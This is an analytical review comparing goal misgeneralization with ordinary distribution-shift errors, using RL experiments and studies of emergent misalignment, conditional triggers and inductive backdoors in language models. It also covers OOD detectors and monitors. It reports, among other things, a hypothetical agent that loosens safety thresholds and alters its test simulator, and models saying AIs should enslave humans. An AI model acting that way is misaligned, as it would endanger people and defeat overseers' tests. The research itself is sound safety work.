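Agents that misgeneralize their goals break the pattern in much the same way. The 2025 maze experiments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* varied the share of training levels on which the proxy and the intended goal called for different behaviour. The share ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with separate runs at zero and 100%. When these levels were rare, agents trained in the ordinary way did well on levels where the goals agreed but badly where they conflicted. Their training scores barely reflected this, because pursuing the proxy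 lowers an agent's score very little when so few levels penalize it, and ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide the difference.

Training scores are a poor guide to test scores in cases of goal misgeneralization, but also when classifiers rely on shortcuts. This favours the sceptic's view that goal misgeneralization adds nothing to ordinary out-of-distribution error. Training scores probably still predict test scores weakly across agents of very different skill, since an agent that falls into the first pit will miss the coin wherever it lies. Nobody seems to have checked this by plotting the two scores for a large and varied set of agents, as Miller and colleagues did for classifiers.

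### Equal scores and different seeds

Models with the same training score can also behave very differently after a shift. In 2019, Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seeds. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on familiar kinds of sentence, but from 0% to 66.2% when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor."

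Ramanauskas and Şimşek found something similar in agents. They trained over 1,000 in a simplified version of the maze where an agent trained to reach a yellow line had preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Across more than 10 million test episodes, they found that a new random seed changed some agents' preferences and sometimes produced an agent that behaved quite unlike the rest.

They also found a less goal-like explanation for the preference. Software stores an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and each agent had learned to find its target through one channel. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent that uses the green channel would see a yellow gem clearly but barely see a red line. In the red channel, the two look equally bright. "It wants yellow things" describes the green-channel agent's choices well enough, but "it approaches whatever is bright in the green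 channel" also predicts that it would approach something green.

Seeds don't always matter this much. In CoinRun, the agents learned to head right with every seed that Langosco and colleagues tried, presumably because heading right is much easier to learn than finding a coin. The choice between two colour channels is closer to random. Ordinary errors vary in the same way, since nearly all networks learn certain shortcuts but learn others only by chance.

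Published averages can hide this variation. For Monster Gridworld, the game with apples and shields, Shah and colleagues trained ten agents at each episode length, then discarded the best and the worst before testing the other eight. This is a reasonable way to show typical behaviour, but it removes the agents that would show how much behaviour depends on the seed. So an engineer should attribute a goal to a particular trained network and test again after retraining, even if the training procedure hasn't changed.

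### A little variety in the training data

Adding a small amount of the right data often fixes an ordinary shortcut, and in CoinRun it fixed goal misgeneralization too. Langosco and colleagues trained several agents, varying how often the coin was placed randomly during training. When it was placed randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents missed far fewer coins in the test. Placing it randomly in more levels helped further.

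They counted two kinds of failure separately. On ordinary levels, they recorded how often the agent died or got stuck, which is a failure of capability. On levels with moved coins, they recorded how often it reached the end without the coin. They also estimated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Even the agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it a little less often than that. Those agents may therefore have had a slight tendency to go for the coin, although Shah and colleagues' agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible.

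In their own version of the experiment, Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the right-hand end of the level, in steps of a tenth of the level's length, and placed it at random within that range. They averaged the results over ten seeds, with 1,000 test episodes for each. Agents trained with the coin in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere.

The two experiments added variety in different ways, and either way was enough. Langosco and colleagues put the coin anywhere on a few levels. In the other experiment, a coin in the last fifth could lie at 80%, 90% or 100% of the level's length, so it was slightly short of the end in about two levels in three.

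More training data of the same kind did not prevent the error. Shah and colleagues' agents could draw on almost 100 million training levels, about 1,000 times as many as in the original experiment, but those trained with the coin always at the end still learned to run to the end. The comparison isn't clean, because the two teams also used different learning algorithms and networks. But it suggests that the number of levels matters much less than whether any of them place the coin somewhere other than the end.

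CoinRun may be an easy case, since two of the three 2025 maze games needed about 10% rather than 2%. An engineer can expect varied data to help, as it does with other errors, but she can't assume that the same percentage will be enough for a different task. She also has to know which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues think people often fail to include the right variety even for image classifiers, and they expect this to be harder for features of the world that never changed during training.

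### Drift towards a constant answer

Engineers often assume that neural networks give wild and overconfident answers on very strange inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs became less like the training data, networks' outputs tended to drift towards a single constant value. That value was often close to the best answer a network could give without looking at the input:

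f\* = the f that minimizes (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Here the yᵢ are the N correct answers in the training data, and L is the penalty for answering f when the correct answer is yᵢ. For a classifier, f\* is how common each label was in training. With ten equally common labels, the network drifts towards giving each a probability of 10%.

To measure how strange a test set was, they trained a small model to tell it apart from the training data. The stranger the set, the closer the networks' outputs were to f\*. This held for image and text networks on eight datasets and with three penalties. They traced the drift to the networks' later layers, where strange inputs produce weaker signals. The output then depends mostly on constants that the network adds at each layer regardless of the input, and together these constants produce an output close to f\*.

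Whether the constant answer is cautious depends on what the network learned to predict. In one test, a system could label an image or abstain, earning 1 for a right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten labels, guessing without looking at the image earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average. As the images got noisier, a network that had learned to predict these rewards gave estimates closer to −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more often. A standard classifier, whose training answers did not include abstaining, kept giving labels.

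Kang and colleagues left multi-step decisions to later research, so whether the pattern holds for agents like the one in CoinRun is an open question. That agent doesn't seem to fit, though. If it couldn't see the screen, its best policy would probably be to keep pressing right and jump now and then. An agent that had drifted to this constant policy would also move right, but it would soon run into an enemy. The actual agent kept dodging enemies, so it was still responding to the screen.

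This isn't a counterexample, however, because the pattern predicts little drift when only the coin has moved. Drift grows as inputs become less like the training data, and nearly everything else on the screen looks as it did in training. The pattern fits capability failures better. When researchers flipped one agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of its map. It may have been giving nearly the same output whatever it saw, although that is a guess.

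Perhaps, then, goal misgeneralization mostly happens after shifts that leave the input familiar enough for the agent's skills to work but matter a lot for what the designers wanted. Adversarial images are similar, and they are among the cases where Kang and colleagues found that the drift did not occur.

### Whether a detector notices the shift

If the networks hardly react to a moved coin, out-of-distribution detectors, which look for unfamiliar inputs, might also miss it. These detectors work fairly well in many ordinary settings. For instance, a classifier's confidence tends to fall on unfamiliar images, so engineers can use low confidence as a warning.

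Trinh and colleagues tested detectors on a CoinRun agent trained on levels with the coin at the end. The agent played levels where the coin had been moved, and whenever a detector raised an alarm, an expert agent trained on such levels chose the next move. The researchers ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared how often the agent got the coin for a given amount of expert help.

Five of the detectors used the probabilities that the agent gave to its possible moves. One of these raised an alarm when the highest probability was unusually low compared with training. Others used Deep SVDD, a more sophisticated method that learns to represent familiar inputs as points inside the smallest possible sphere and flags any input that lands far from the centre. One version received the raw screen, and another received the agent's internal representation of it.

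Every method did better than no help, but so did asking for help at random, with a fixed probability at each step. Random asking clearly beat all five detectors that used the agent's move probabilities, and it did about as well as Deep SVDD. The five detectors rarely raised an alarm when the coin appeared. They mostly raised it after the agent had passed the coin and reached the right-hand wall without the level ending. Random requests were spread over the whole level, so some came early enough for the expert to steer the agent to the coin.

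Plaut, who worked on both projects, describes a 2026 follow-up by Pavel Czempin and colleagues. In this version, the expert keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. The baseline decides at random at the start of each level whether to hand over control. Neither Deep SVDD nor an ensemble, which measures disagreement among several networks, beat this baseline.

Two simple methods did best. One asks for help when the agent's highest move probability is low. The other ignores the screen and the agent, and asks with a fixed probability q at every step. The chance that it has asked by step t is

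1 − (1 − q)ᵗ

If q is 1%, the agent has a 39% chance of having asked by step 50 and a 99% chance by step 500. An agent that happens to hit the coin quickly will often finish the level without help, while one standing at the wall will almost certainly get help before long. Plaut compares this to a person who asks for help after working on a task for a while without solving it. The method therefore works much like a time-out, but only because standing at the wall does no harm. If reaching the wall killed the agent, help would often arrive too late.

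A little surprisingly, asking for help when confidence was low did very well in the follow-up, though it had lost to random requests in 2024. The most likely reason is the change in how help works. An agent that becomes unsure at the wall gains little from one expert move to the left if it then runs right again, but it gains a lot if the expert takes over and goes back for the coin. The gaps between methods were also fairly small, with average returns from a little over 8 to about 9.6 out of 10, because even an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it.

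These results show that some established detectors failed on one case of goal misgeneralization, but they don't show that the misplaced goal caused the failure. Plaut hypothesizes that moving the coin, a small yellow object, is a subtler change than detectors are usually designed to catch, and Trinh and colleagues point out that the coin takes up very few pixels. A sceptic can accept these results and argue that detectors miss small changes regardless of what the agent does next.

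A fair test would compare the moved coin with a change of about the same size on the screen that breaks the agent's competence, such as a small new hazard it fails to avoid. If detectors missed both equally often, the size of the change would explain the result. If they caught the hazard but missed the coin, the defenders would have found a real difference, and engineers would need different detectors for goal misgeneralization. Researchers could also test a large visual change that leaves the agent's skills intact.

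Detectors have limits elsewhere too. MATS, a research programme for people working on AI safety, describes a study that added detectors to models that monitor a language model's conversations for unsafe behaviour. The best combination still missed more than half of the unsafe cases. It raised the share caught from 39% to 45%, a bigger gain than the researchers got from a monitoring model with 20 times as many parameters.

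### Errors that lead to further errors

An agent's mistake changes what it sees next, so one error can lead to others, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed in 2010 how one error leads to others in imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions.

Suppose the system makes a wrong move with probability ε at each step while it is in situations the expert would also have reached. In the worst case, a single wrong move takes it somewhere unfamiliar from which it never recovers, and it loses 1 point at every step from then on. If an episode lasts T steps, a mistake at the start costs T points, a mistake at the second step costs T − 1, and so on. The expected loss is therefore at most

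ε × (T + (T − 1) + ... + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of T. With ε at one in 1,000, the limit is about 5 points for an episode of 100 steps and about 20 for one of 200 steps. Doubling the length quadruples the possible loss. This is a worst case, and a system that can find its way back will lose much less.

Goal misgeneralization can begin without an error in execution. The agent that followed its misleading partner kept losing reward by competently repeating the same behaviour, while its situation became no less familiar. In such cases, the total loss grows in proportion to the length of the episode.

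Tree Gridworld is closer to the compounding pattern. In this small game from Shah and colleagues, an agent earns 1 point for each tree it cuts down, on a grid that can hold ten trees. New trees appear at random, and the chance of one at each step depends on n, the number of trees still standing:

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × ln(1 + n) / ln 11)

The effect of cutting the last tree is drastic:

| Trees left | Chance of a new tree at each step | Average wait for a new tree |
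| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 28.8% | 3.5 steps |
| 5 | 22.4% | 4.5 steps |
| 1 | 8.7% | 11.5 steps |
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 steps |

The best policy is to cut trees when there are many and leave them alone when there are few. The agent learns as it plays on 256 copies of the grid at once, and the game never restarts. At first it moves at random and rarely cuts a tree, so most copies stay full. As it gets better at cutting, its reward rises. It then clears nearly every copy and earns almost nothing for a long time. By the end it has learned to mostly leave trees alone when there are six or fewer and cut them when there are seven or more. In other runs, where the researchers set the chance of regrowth on a bare grid to zero, the agent cut down every tree and never recovered.

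The agent created its own distribution shift, as an imitation learner does after a wrong move, but it did so by getting better at cutting trees. While it was clumsy, every improvement in cutting brought more reward, so its experience fit both "cut trees as fast as possible" and "cut trees sustainably". Once it was skilled enough to clear the grid, the two goals required different behavior. Making this agent more skilled at cutting would therefore bring on the shift sooner, whereas reducing an imitation learner's rate of mistakes delays it.

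Tree Gridworld is a debatable example of goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues' definition requires that a little tuning would get the agent to do the intended task, and this agent took a long time to learn to cut sustainably. It may have lacked the ability to take regrowth into account, which would make this a capability failure. Or the delay may have had more to do with the bare grids, which gave the agent almost nothing to learn from. Taking an agent from the moment of its highest early reward and briefly training it on grids with only a few trees would help to settle this.

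### Better models and worse outcomes

Richard Ngo and colleagues have argued that goal misgeneralization can be an exception to the general expectation that more capable models make fewer errors. As *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* summarizes their point, a technique that makes a system's capabilities more robust without correcting its goal could make outcomes worse, because the system would use its greater capabilities to pursue the wrong goal.

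The logic is sound if the wrong goal is harmful. Suppose a version of CoinRun deducted 10 points for reaching the wall. An agent that reached it on half of its attempts would lose 5 points per level on average, and an agent that always reached it would lose 10. The real game has no penalty for reaching the wall, so a more capable agent would probably collect more coins, since it would survive long enough to bump into them.

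Nobody seems to have measured the effect directly by training agents at several levels of ability toward the same wrong goal and comparing the results. Shah and colleagues list the effect of scale on goal misgeneralization as a question for future research. They found that the agent with the misleading partner scored far worse than an agent moving at random. Competence can therefore be worse than none, but this single case doesn't show what happens as a competent agent becomes more capable.

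Tree Gridworld comes closest to a measurement. The agent's reward rose with its skill, collapsed when it became good enough to clear the grid of trees, and recovered when it learned to cut them more sparingly. The recovery depended on the agent still receiving correct rewards after the failure and on a few trees growing back. An agent that had stopped learning before it cleared the grid could not have recovered.

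Langosco and colleagues cite earlier research for the claim that agents pursuing imperfect proxies may fail suddenly as they become more capable. However, some of that research concerns agents whose designers gave them a faulty reward. The danger may be similar, but in those cases training itself reinforces the wrong behaviour, so more training should make it worse.

With correct rewards, more training can instead improve the goal. In one of the three 2025 maze games, agents that trained for much longer were slightly less likely to misgeneralize, provided that some of their levels separated the proxy from the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also suggests that more capable systems could help, since they should be better at finding the rare training situations in which an agent's goal is wrong. Like the argument from Ngo and colleagues, this is an extrapolation.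 In one of the games, however, the more flexible of two methods for finding such situations did worse than ordinary training because it relied on poor estimates of how well an agent could have done.

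## Whether the harm differs from that of other errors

Goal misgeneralization might also deserve its own name because of the damage it can do. Langosco and colleagues write that an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can reach "arbitrarily bad states", whereas an incompetent agent causes only accidents. If they are right, an engineer who finds that a system failed competently learns something about how bad the failure could get, even if its cause was ordinary.

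### Following the wrong partner

The best evidence comes from the agent that followed a misleading partner to coloured spheres in the wrong order. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, built it to learn the hidden order from other players. The agent always earns 1 point for the first sphere it enters. After that, it earns 1 point for entering the next sphere in the correct order, which can run forwards or backwards, and loses 1 for entering a wrong sphere. After a mistake, it continues as if the wrong sphere had been its first.

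Shah and colleagues tested the trained agent in a 32-metre-square world with five spheres, using 100 random seeds for each kind of partner. One partner visited the spheres in the right order, one acted at random, and one, the "anti-expert", always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent collected a large negative reward with the anti-expert, whereas doing nothing or acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

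The gap comes from the scoring rules. An agent that exactly copies the anti-expert earns 1 point for the first sphere and loses 1 for each later one, so it has 2 − k points after k spheres, or −3 after five and −18 after twenty. An agent that moves at random will seldom reach enough spheres to lose much.

Skill at getting around explains only part of the loss. Suppose an agent could navigate perfectly but picked each new sphere at random from the other four. After a mistake, two of the four would be right, because the order can run either way, and its average score for the next sphere would be 0. After a right choice, only one of the four would continue the order, for an average of −0.5. In the long run the agent would be in the first situation 60% of the time and in the second 40%, so it would lose about

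0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 points per sphere

The agent that follows the anti-expert loses a full point per sphere. This comparison is calculated from the rules, not measured, but it suggests that most of the loss comes from the partner always being wrong. The researchers chose that partner to be as bad as possible. An agent with the same tendency to follow earns k points after k spheres when its partner is good.

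It is also doubtful that the agent could have done what its designers wanted. Bhoopchand and colleagues found that it couldn't solve the task without a partner present, so it may not have been able to work out the right order from its negative rewards. If a little tuning wouldn't have fixed that, the case doesn't meet part of Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, though the loss is still real.

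### Counting the cost without a goal

A sceptic can accept that following the anti-expert is worse than standing still and point out that the score already shows this. Engineers don't have to treat all errors alike. They can give each outcome s a cost C(s) and calculate

expected cost = Σ P(s) × C(s)

where P(s) is the probability that the system brings about s. This ranks the agent that follows the anti-expert below the agent that gets stuck, without mentioning what either was trying to do.

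The costs have to apply to outcomes, not to single decisions, as an invented example shows. Two controllers each make 1,000 decisions about letting water into a tank, and each gets one in ten wrong. Each wrong decision leaves the tank with a litre too much or too little, and nothing later corrects it. Controller A is equally likely to err in either direction, while controller B always lets in too much. The tank overflows when it is 50 litres too full, and an overflow costs £10,000.

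| | Controller A | Controller B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of errors | 100 | 100 |
| Average excess after 1,000 decisions, ignoring the overflow | 0 litres | 100 litres |
| Variance of the excess | 100 | 90 |
| Average squared excess | 100 | 10,090 |
| Chance of an overflow | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Nearly certain |
| Expected cost | Less than £0.01 | About £10,000 |

The controllers have the same error rate, but they differ in expected loss and in average squared excess. The average squared excess is the square of the average excess, which statisticians call squared bias, plus the variance. B's error is nearly all bias because its mistakes add up instead of cancelling out.

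Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply this kind of split to language models. They give a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and measure how much of its error repeats and how much varies from run to run. On science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, the share that varied was larger when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The researchers therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents and less like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

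The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. A few consistent mistakes can also do more harm than many scattered ones, so a type of mistake's share of the error may differ from its share of the harm. But the method supports the sceptic's case, because it separates consistent from inconsistent failures using only a target and repeated trials. It also shows that a consistent failure doesn't require a goal. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time, its error is all bias, but nobody would say it is pursuing that answer.

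### Knowing the cost beforehand

The formula for expected cost is easy to use after a failure but harder to use beforehand, because the engineer has to estimate P(s) for conditions the system has never encountered. The system's training record may not help with that estimate.

Attributing a goal to the agent can supply the missing forecast, but so can a simple rule about its behavior. Anyone who knew that the agent follows its partner could have predicted from the scoring rules that it would lose points when paired with an anti-expert. Bhoopchand and colleagues saw the agent follow wrong demonstrations, and even repeat the wrong route after the partner had left. They called this unsurprising because the agent had trained only with near-perfect experts.

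The goal matters more when someone tries to limit the damage. Suppose engineers fit the tank with a drain that opens when the water is 20 litres too high. If controller B has a badly calibrated sensor, the drain solves the problem. If B acts to keep the tank as full as possible and can control more than one valve, it may let water in faster or shut the drain. Until the drain was fitted, both versions of B could have had the same record and the same expected damage. An engineer who considered the second possibility would know to test the drain with the controller running.

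One can also look for harmful situations without specifying the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* searches for training levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. Searching for low scores is less reliable. Suppose the agent scores 1 out of a possible 1 on one level and 4 out of a possible 10 on another. A search for low scores picks the first level, where the agent has done nothing wrong, while a search for high regret picks the second.

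A search like this needs a correct reward, a decent estimate of the best possible score and a simulator that can produce the costly situation. No simulator can produce some of the situations that worry alignment researchers. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that writes code and whose goal is to get people to click the "merge" button that accepts it. For a long time it gets the most clicks by writing good code, so its record is excellent. Later it steals money by hacking into financial systems and bribes people to click. They consider the story quite implausible as written, and it assumes a far more capable system than any in their experiments. But someone who suspected that goal would have a reason, which the system's record of errors wouldn't provide, to ask how else it could get people to click.

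An engineer can describe an agent's goal almost correctly and still badly misjudge the harm that results. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a reward function that mistakenly gives a little reward for an instrumental goal, something useful only as a step towards the real goal. The real goal gives a large reward, M, but pursuing it commits the agent to a very long time in another state. Staying at the instrumental goal gives M/20 per step on average. If each attempt at the real goal takes more than 20 steps in all, the agent gets more reward by staying, so it never pursues the real goal. The example concerns a faulty reward, but a learned goal with the same small flaw would lead to the same behaviour.

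### Harm with and without competence

Langosco and colleagues support their claim about arbitrarily bad states by citing a mathematical model from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In the model, resources are limited, and a person who cares about several things gives an agent a reward function that covers only some of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out the conditions under which optimizing that reward indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. The reward in their model is incomplete from the start, but the argument could also apply to a goal that an agent learned from correct feedback, if the agent kept optimizing it without limit. The CoinRun agent can't do that because its level is finite.

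*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a related result about faulty objectives, under conditions in which random or simple behaviour is safe and catastrophe results from competence. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acts at random, it will struggle even to get a change accepted. A very capable agent rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated tests might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passes.

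This result depends on the assumption that incompetence is safe. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic only if it falls below a threshold no higher than the best expected performance of a policy chosen in complete ignorance. The assumption seems reasonable for code that nobody accepts, but it would be a poor one for an autopilot at 10,000 metres, because a plane may crash if its autopilot stops doing anything sensible. The sphere game is also forgiving, since an agent loses nothing by standing still. If agents lost a point for each second they stood still, the one that got stuck could easily have had the worse score.

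So competence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a failure to be disastrous. When the language model Gopher asked "What's 6?", the user only had to type one extra reply. Marklund and colleagues themselves describe most known cases of AI systems exploiting faulty rewards as benign. A more competent system can bring about more outcomes, both good and bad. The harm depends on which ones it brings about and on how much people have let it control.

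### Harm outside the laboratory

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, Hadshar (2023) found no evidence of real-world harm from goal misgeneralization. All the examples in the review came from demonstrations, not deployed systems, and some involved very crude differences between training and test. Hadshar used published research, a database of examples and interviews with six AI researchers. None of the six was sceptical of existential risk from AI, so they had good reason to mention any harmful case they knew of.

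The review did find harm from systems with faulty objectives. Developers had trained a healthcare screening system, deployed in 2019, to predict the cost of patients' care. Because Black patients had less access to care, less money was spent on them, and the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. Hadshar counts this as specification gaming, since cost was the wrong target. Suppose the developers had instead trained the system on correct labels for sickness, but it had learned to track cost in a population where the two went together. Shah and colleagues could then call it goal misgeneralization, but the patients would suffer the same harm.

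Harmful cases may be lacking because goal misgeneralization is not a serious problem in practice, or because it becomes serious only in systems more goal-directed than those of 2023. Hadshar also suggests that developers are unlikely to deploy a system whose wrong goal makes it perform poorly, but this protects people only if the poor performance shows up before deployment.

Later evidence has not clearly changed this finding, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses CoinRun to illustrate the problem. Language-model agents have since caused incidents outside their test environments. To count one of these as harm from goal misgeneralization, an investigator would have to show that the agent's training feedback was correct.

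## Judging failures of language models

A language model often learns from the ratings of many people, who may disagree. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the training feedback was correct, and this is hard to establish when raters disagree.

### Advice on shoplifting

InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it suggested switching bar codes, hiding food in clothing and bribing an employee. Shah and colleagues speculate that few of the questions in its fine-tuning were harmful. If so, a model that always gave informative answers would have done as well in training as one that gave them only when they wouldn't cause harm.

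InstructGPT gave shoplifting tips, but OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness. Shah later suggested asking how the raters would have reacted if the model had politely declined. If they would have preferred the tips, the model did what the feedback favoured, and the case is specification gaming. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had been split, so Shah and colleagues left the case open.

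If the raters were split, the feedback may have been neither correct nor incorrect. A common way to turn ratings into rewards is to fit the difference between two answers' rewards to the odds that a rater prefers one of them:

r(tips) − r(refusal) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of raters who prefer the tips. If 90% prefer them, the reward for the tips is 2.2 higher than for the refusal, and if 10% do, it is 2.2 lower. At 50% the rewards are equal, so training favours neither answer.

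Even if the raters had clearly wanted refusals, saying that the model is trying to be informative predicts little more than saying that it answers the question it gets. A question with a false premise, such as why shops stop using cameras after six o'clock, might distinguish the two descriptions. A model that was trying to inform people would correct the premise if it knew the premise was false, while one with a habit of answering might make up a reason.

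### Insecure code and malicious answers

Emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning leads to harmful answers on unrelated subjects, is a much better-studied failure. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests.

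It also gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans, 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to coding, whereas the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code also did not have it in these tests when the user had explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the intent implied by the examples matters more than the code. Slipping a flaw into someone's program makes an assistant look malicious in a way that supplying a flawed program for a lesson doesn't.

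They consider this a different phenomenon from goal misgeneralization and call the behaviour diffuse and "non-goal-directed". *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also treats the two separately in its related work. This view fits the evidence well. A model whose goal was to harm people should help with harmful requests, but the insecure-code models typically still refused them. The refusals are unlikely to have been an attempt to hide a harmful goal, because the models also volunteered that AIs should enslave humans. Shah and colleagues also look for near-optimal performance on some other task, and a misalignment rate of 20% is far from that.

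### Correct for whom?

Whether the feedback was correct depends on what the developer wanted. If insecure code gets into the training data of a model meant to be a safe assistant, the examples are wrong, and so is the feedback. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes an even clearer case of incorrect feedback. In one experiment, graders rewarded inaccurate answers during reinforcement learning, and the models became broadly misaligned.

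But developers sometimes want a model that misbehaves in one narrow way. Betley and colleagues mention fine-tuning models for red teaming, where testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. If a developer wants a model that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves normally, all 6,000 examples are correct and only the malice is unintended. The same model, trained on the same data, therefore meets the requirement for this developer but not for one who wants secure code.

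Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report a more awkward case in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted human-written answers to chemistry questions. Both sets caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. It is hard to see what was wrong with the feedback in the upvoted set.

One possible explanation is that new training partly overwrites a model's earlier safety training, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Gupta and colleagues found that harmless but odd material also produced some misaligned answers, which supports this explanation. To the extent that forgetting is the cause, the sceptic's description is better, because the model has lost something it had learned and needn't have acquired a new aim.

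### A character instead of a goal

Many researchers explain emergent misalignment with personas. A language model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of character, and fine-tuning changes which character it tends to play. A malicious character might well write insecure code without mentioning that it's insecure, so training on such code makes the model more likely to play that character on other subjects too. A persona has attitudes and a manner, but it needn't be working toward any outcome.

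Wang and colleagues looked for personas inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. Strengthening a feature they call the "toxic persona" made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

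This feature sometimes gave earlier warning than the model's sampled answers that a training procedure would cause misalignment, so it has some predictive value of its own. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results in four other models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for the sources of such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

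Knowing the persona also helps predict what the misaligned answers will be like. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, its suggestions to a user who needed money quickly included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The description "out-of-distribution error" would have fitted a muddled answer just as well.

A persona should also affect what a model says about itself, but here the account fits the evidence less well. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad material, then asked each version whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned AI fitted it better. The versions trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96–100% of trials. The versions trained on insecure code, bad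 security advice and bad legal advice always chose the aligned one. Yet across ten attempts at each question, these three gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

If the persona account allows for villains who lie about being villains, it doesn't predict whether a model with a malicious persona will admit or deny malice. The split also isn't quite as clear as the two-way choice suggests. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is fully misaligned, the three versions that chose the aligned description rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model.

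### Fish, Python and the wrong instruction

The persona account also doesn't predict when the malicious character will appear. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that seemed safe on the usual questions because their bad training data had been diluted, followed by good data or presented as acceptable. They then added cues from the bad data to the questions. In one experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was ordinary recipes without fish.

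| Model and training | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | The user is bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat | The answer must be a Python string | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless chats | The answer must be a Python string | Near zero | 0.41% |
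| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users had asked for | The question is for class materials | Near zero | 7.1% |

In the earlier result, asking openly for insecure code to teach a class seemed to prevent emergent misalignment. The last row shows that in GPT-4.1 the request had partly hidden the misalignment. GPT-4o showed no such clear effect.

Saying that the model wants to harm people doesn't predict that its answers will change when fishing comes up. Saying that it wants to harm people whenever fish come up only restates the result. A learned association between fish and poisonous advice predicts the change directly. The association helps to predict when the model will give harmful answers, but it doesn't alone explain why a model that has seen only poisonous recipes gives other kinds of harmful answer when asked about a fishing trip. The persona helps to predict what those answers will say.

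The same division of labour appears in an experiment from *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, a December 2025 paper by Betley and others. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions that asked for answers in an unusual format. The answers to those 90 questions matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Afterwards the model normally identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved well, but when a question asked for the unusual format, it took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. Someone who considered only the individual answers, such as a harmless taste for Wagner, would probably not have expected this.

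Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with an added instruction, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This technique, called inoculation prompting, supplies a harmless explanation for odd training examples, in the hope that the model won't behave the same way elsewhere. The technique often worked. When asked for their names in the unusual format but without the instruction, most of the new models almost never answered "Hitler", whereas models trained without the instruction had done so 31% of the time.

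Restoring the instruction raised the rate at which models claimed to be Hitler to nearly 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also led them to claim this at substantial rates. A model that acted on the meaning of that instruction should not have done so. An association with its wording predicts the result better, though still not reliably. Among models that differed only in their random seeds, some never claimed to be Hitler when given the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", while others did so 90% of the time.

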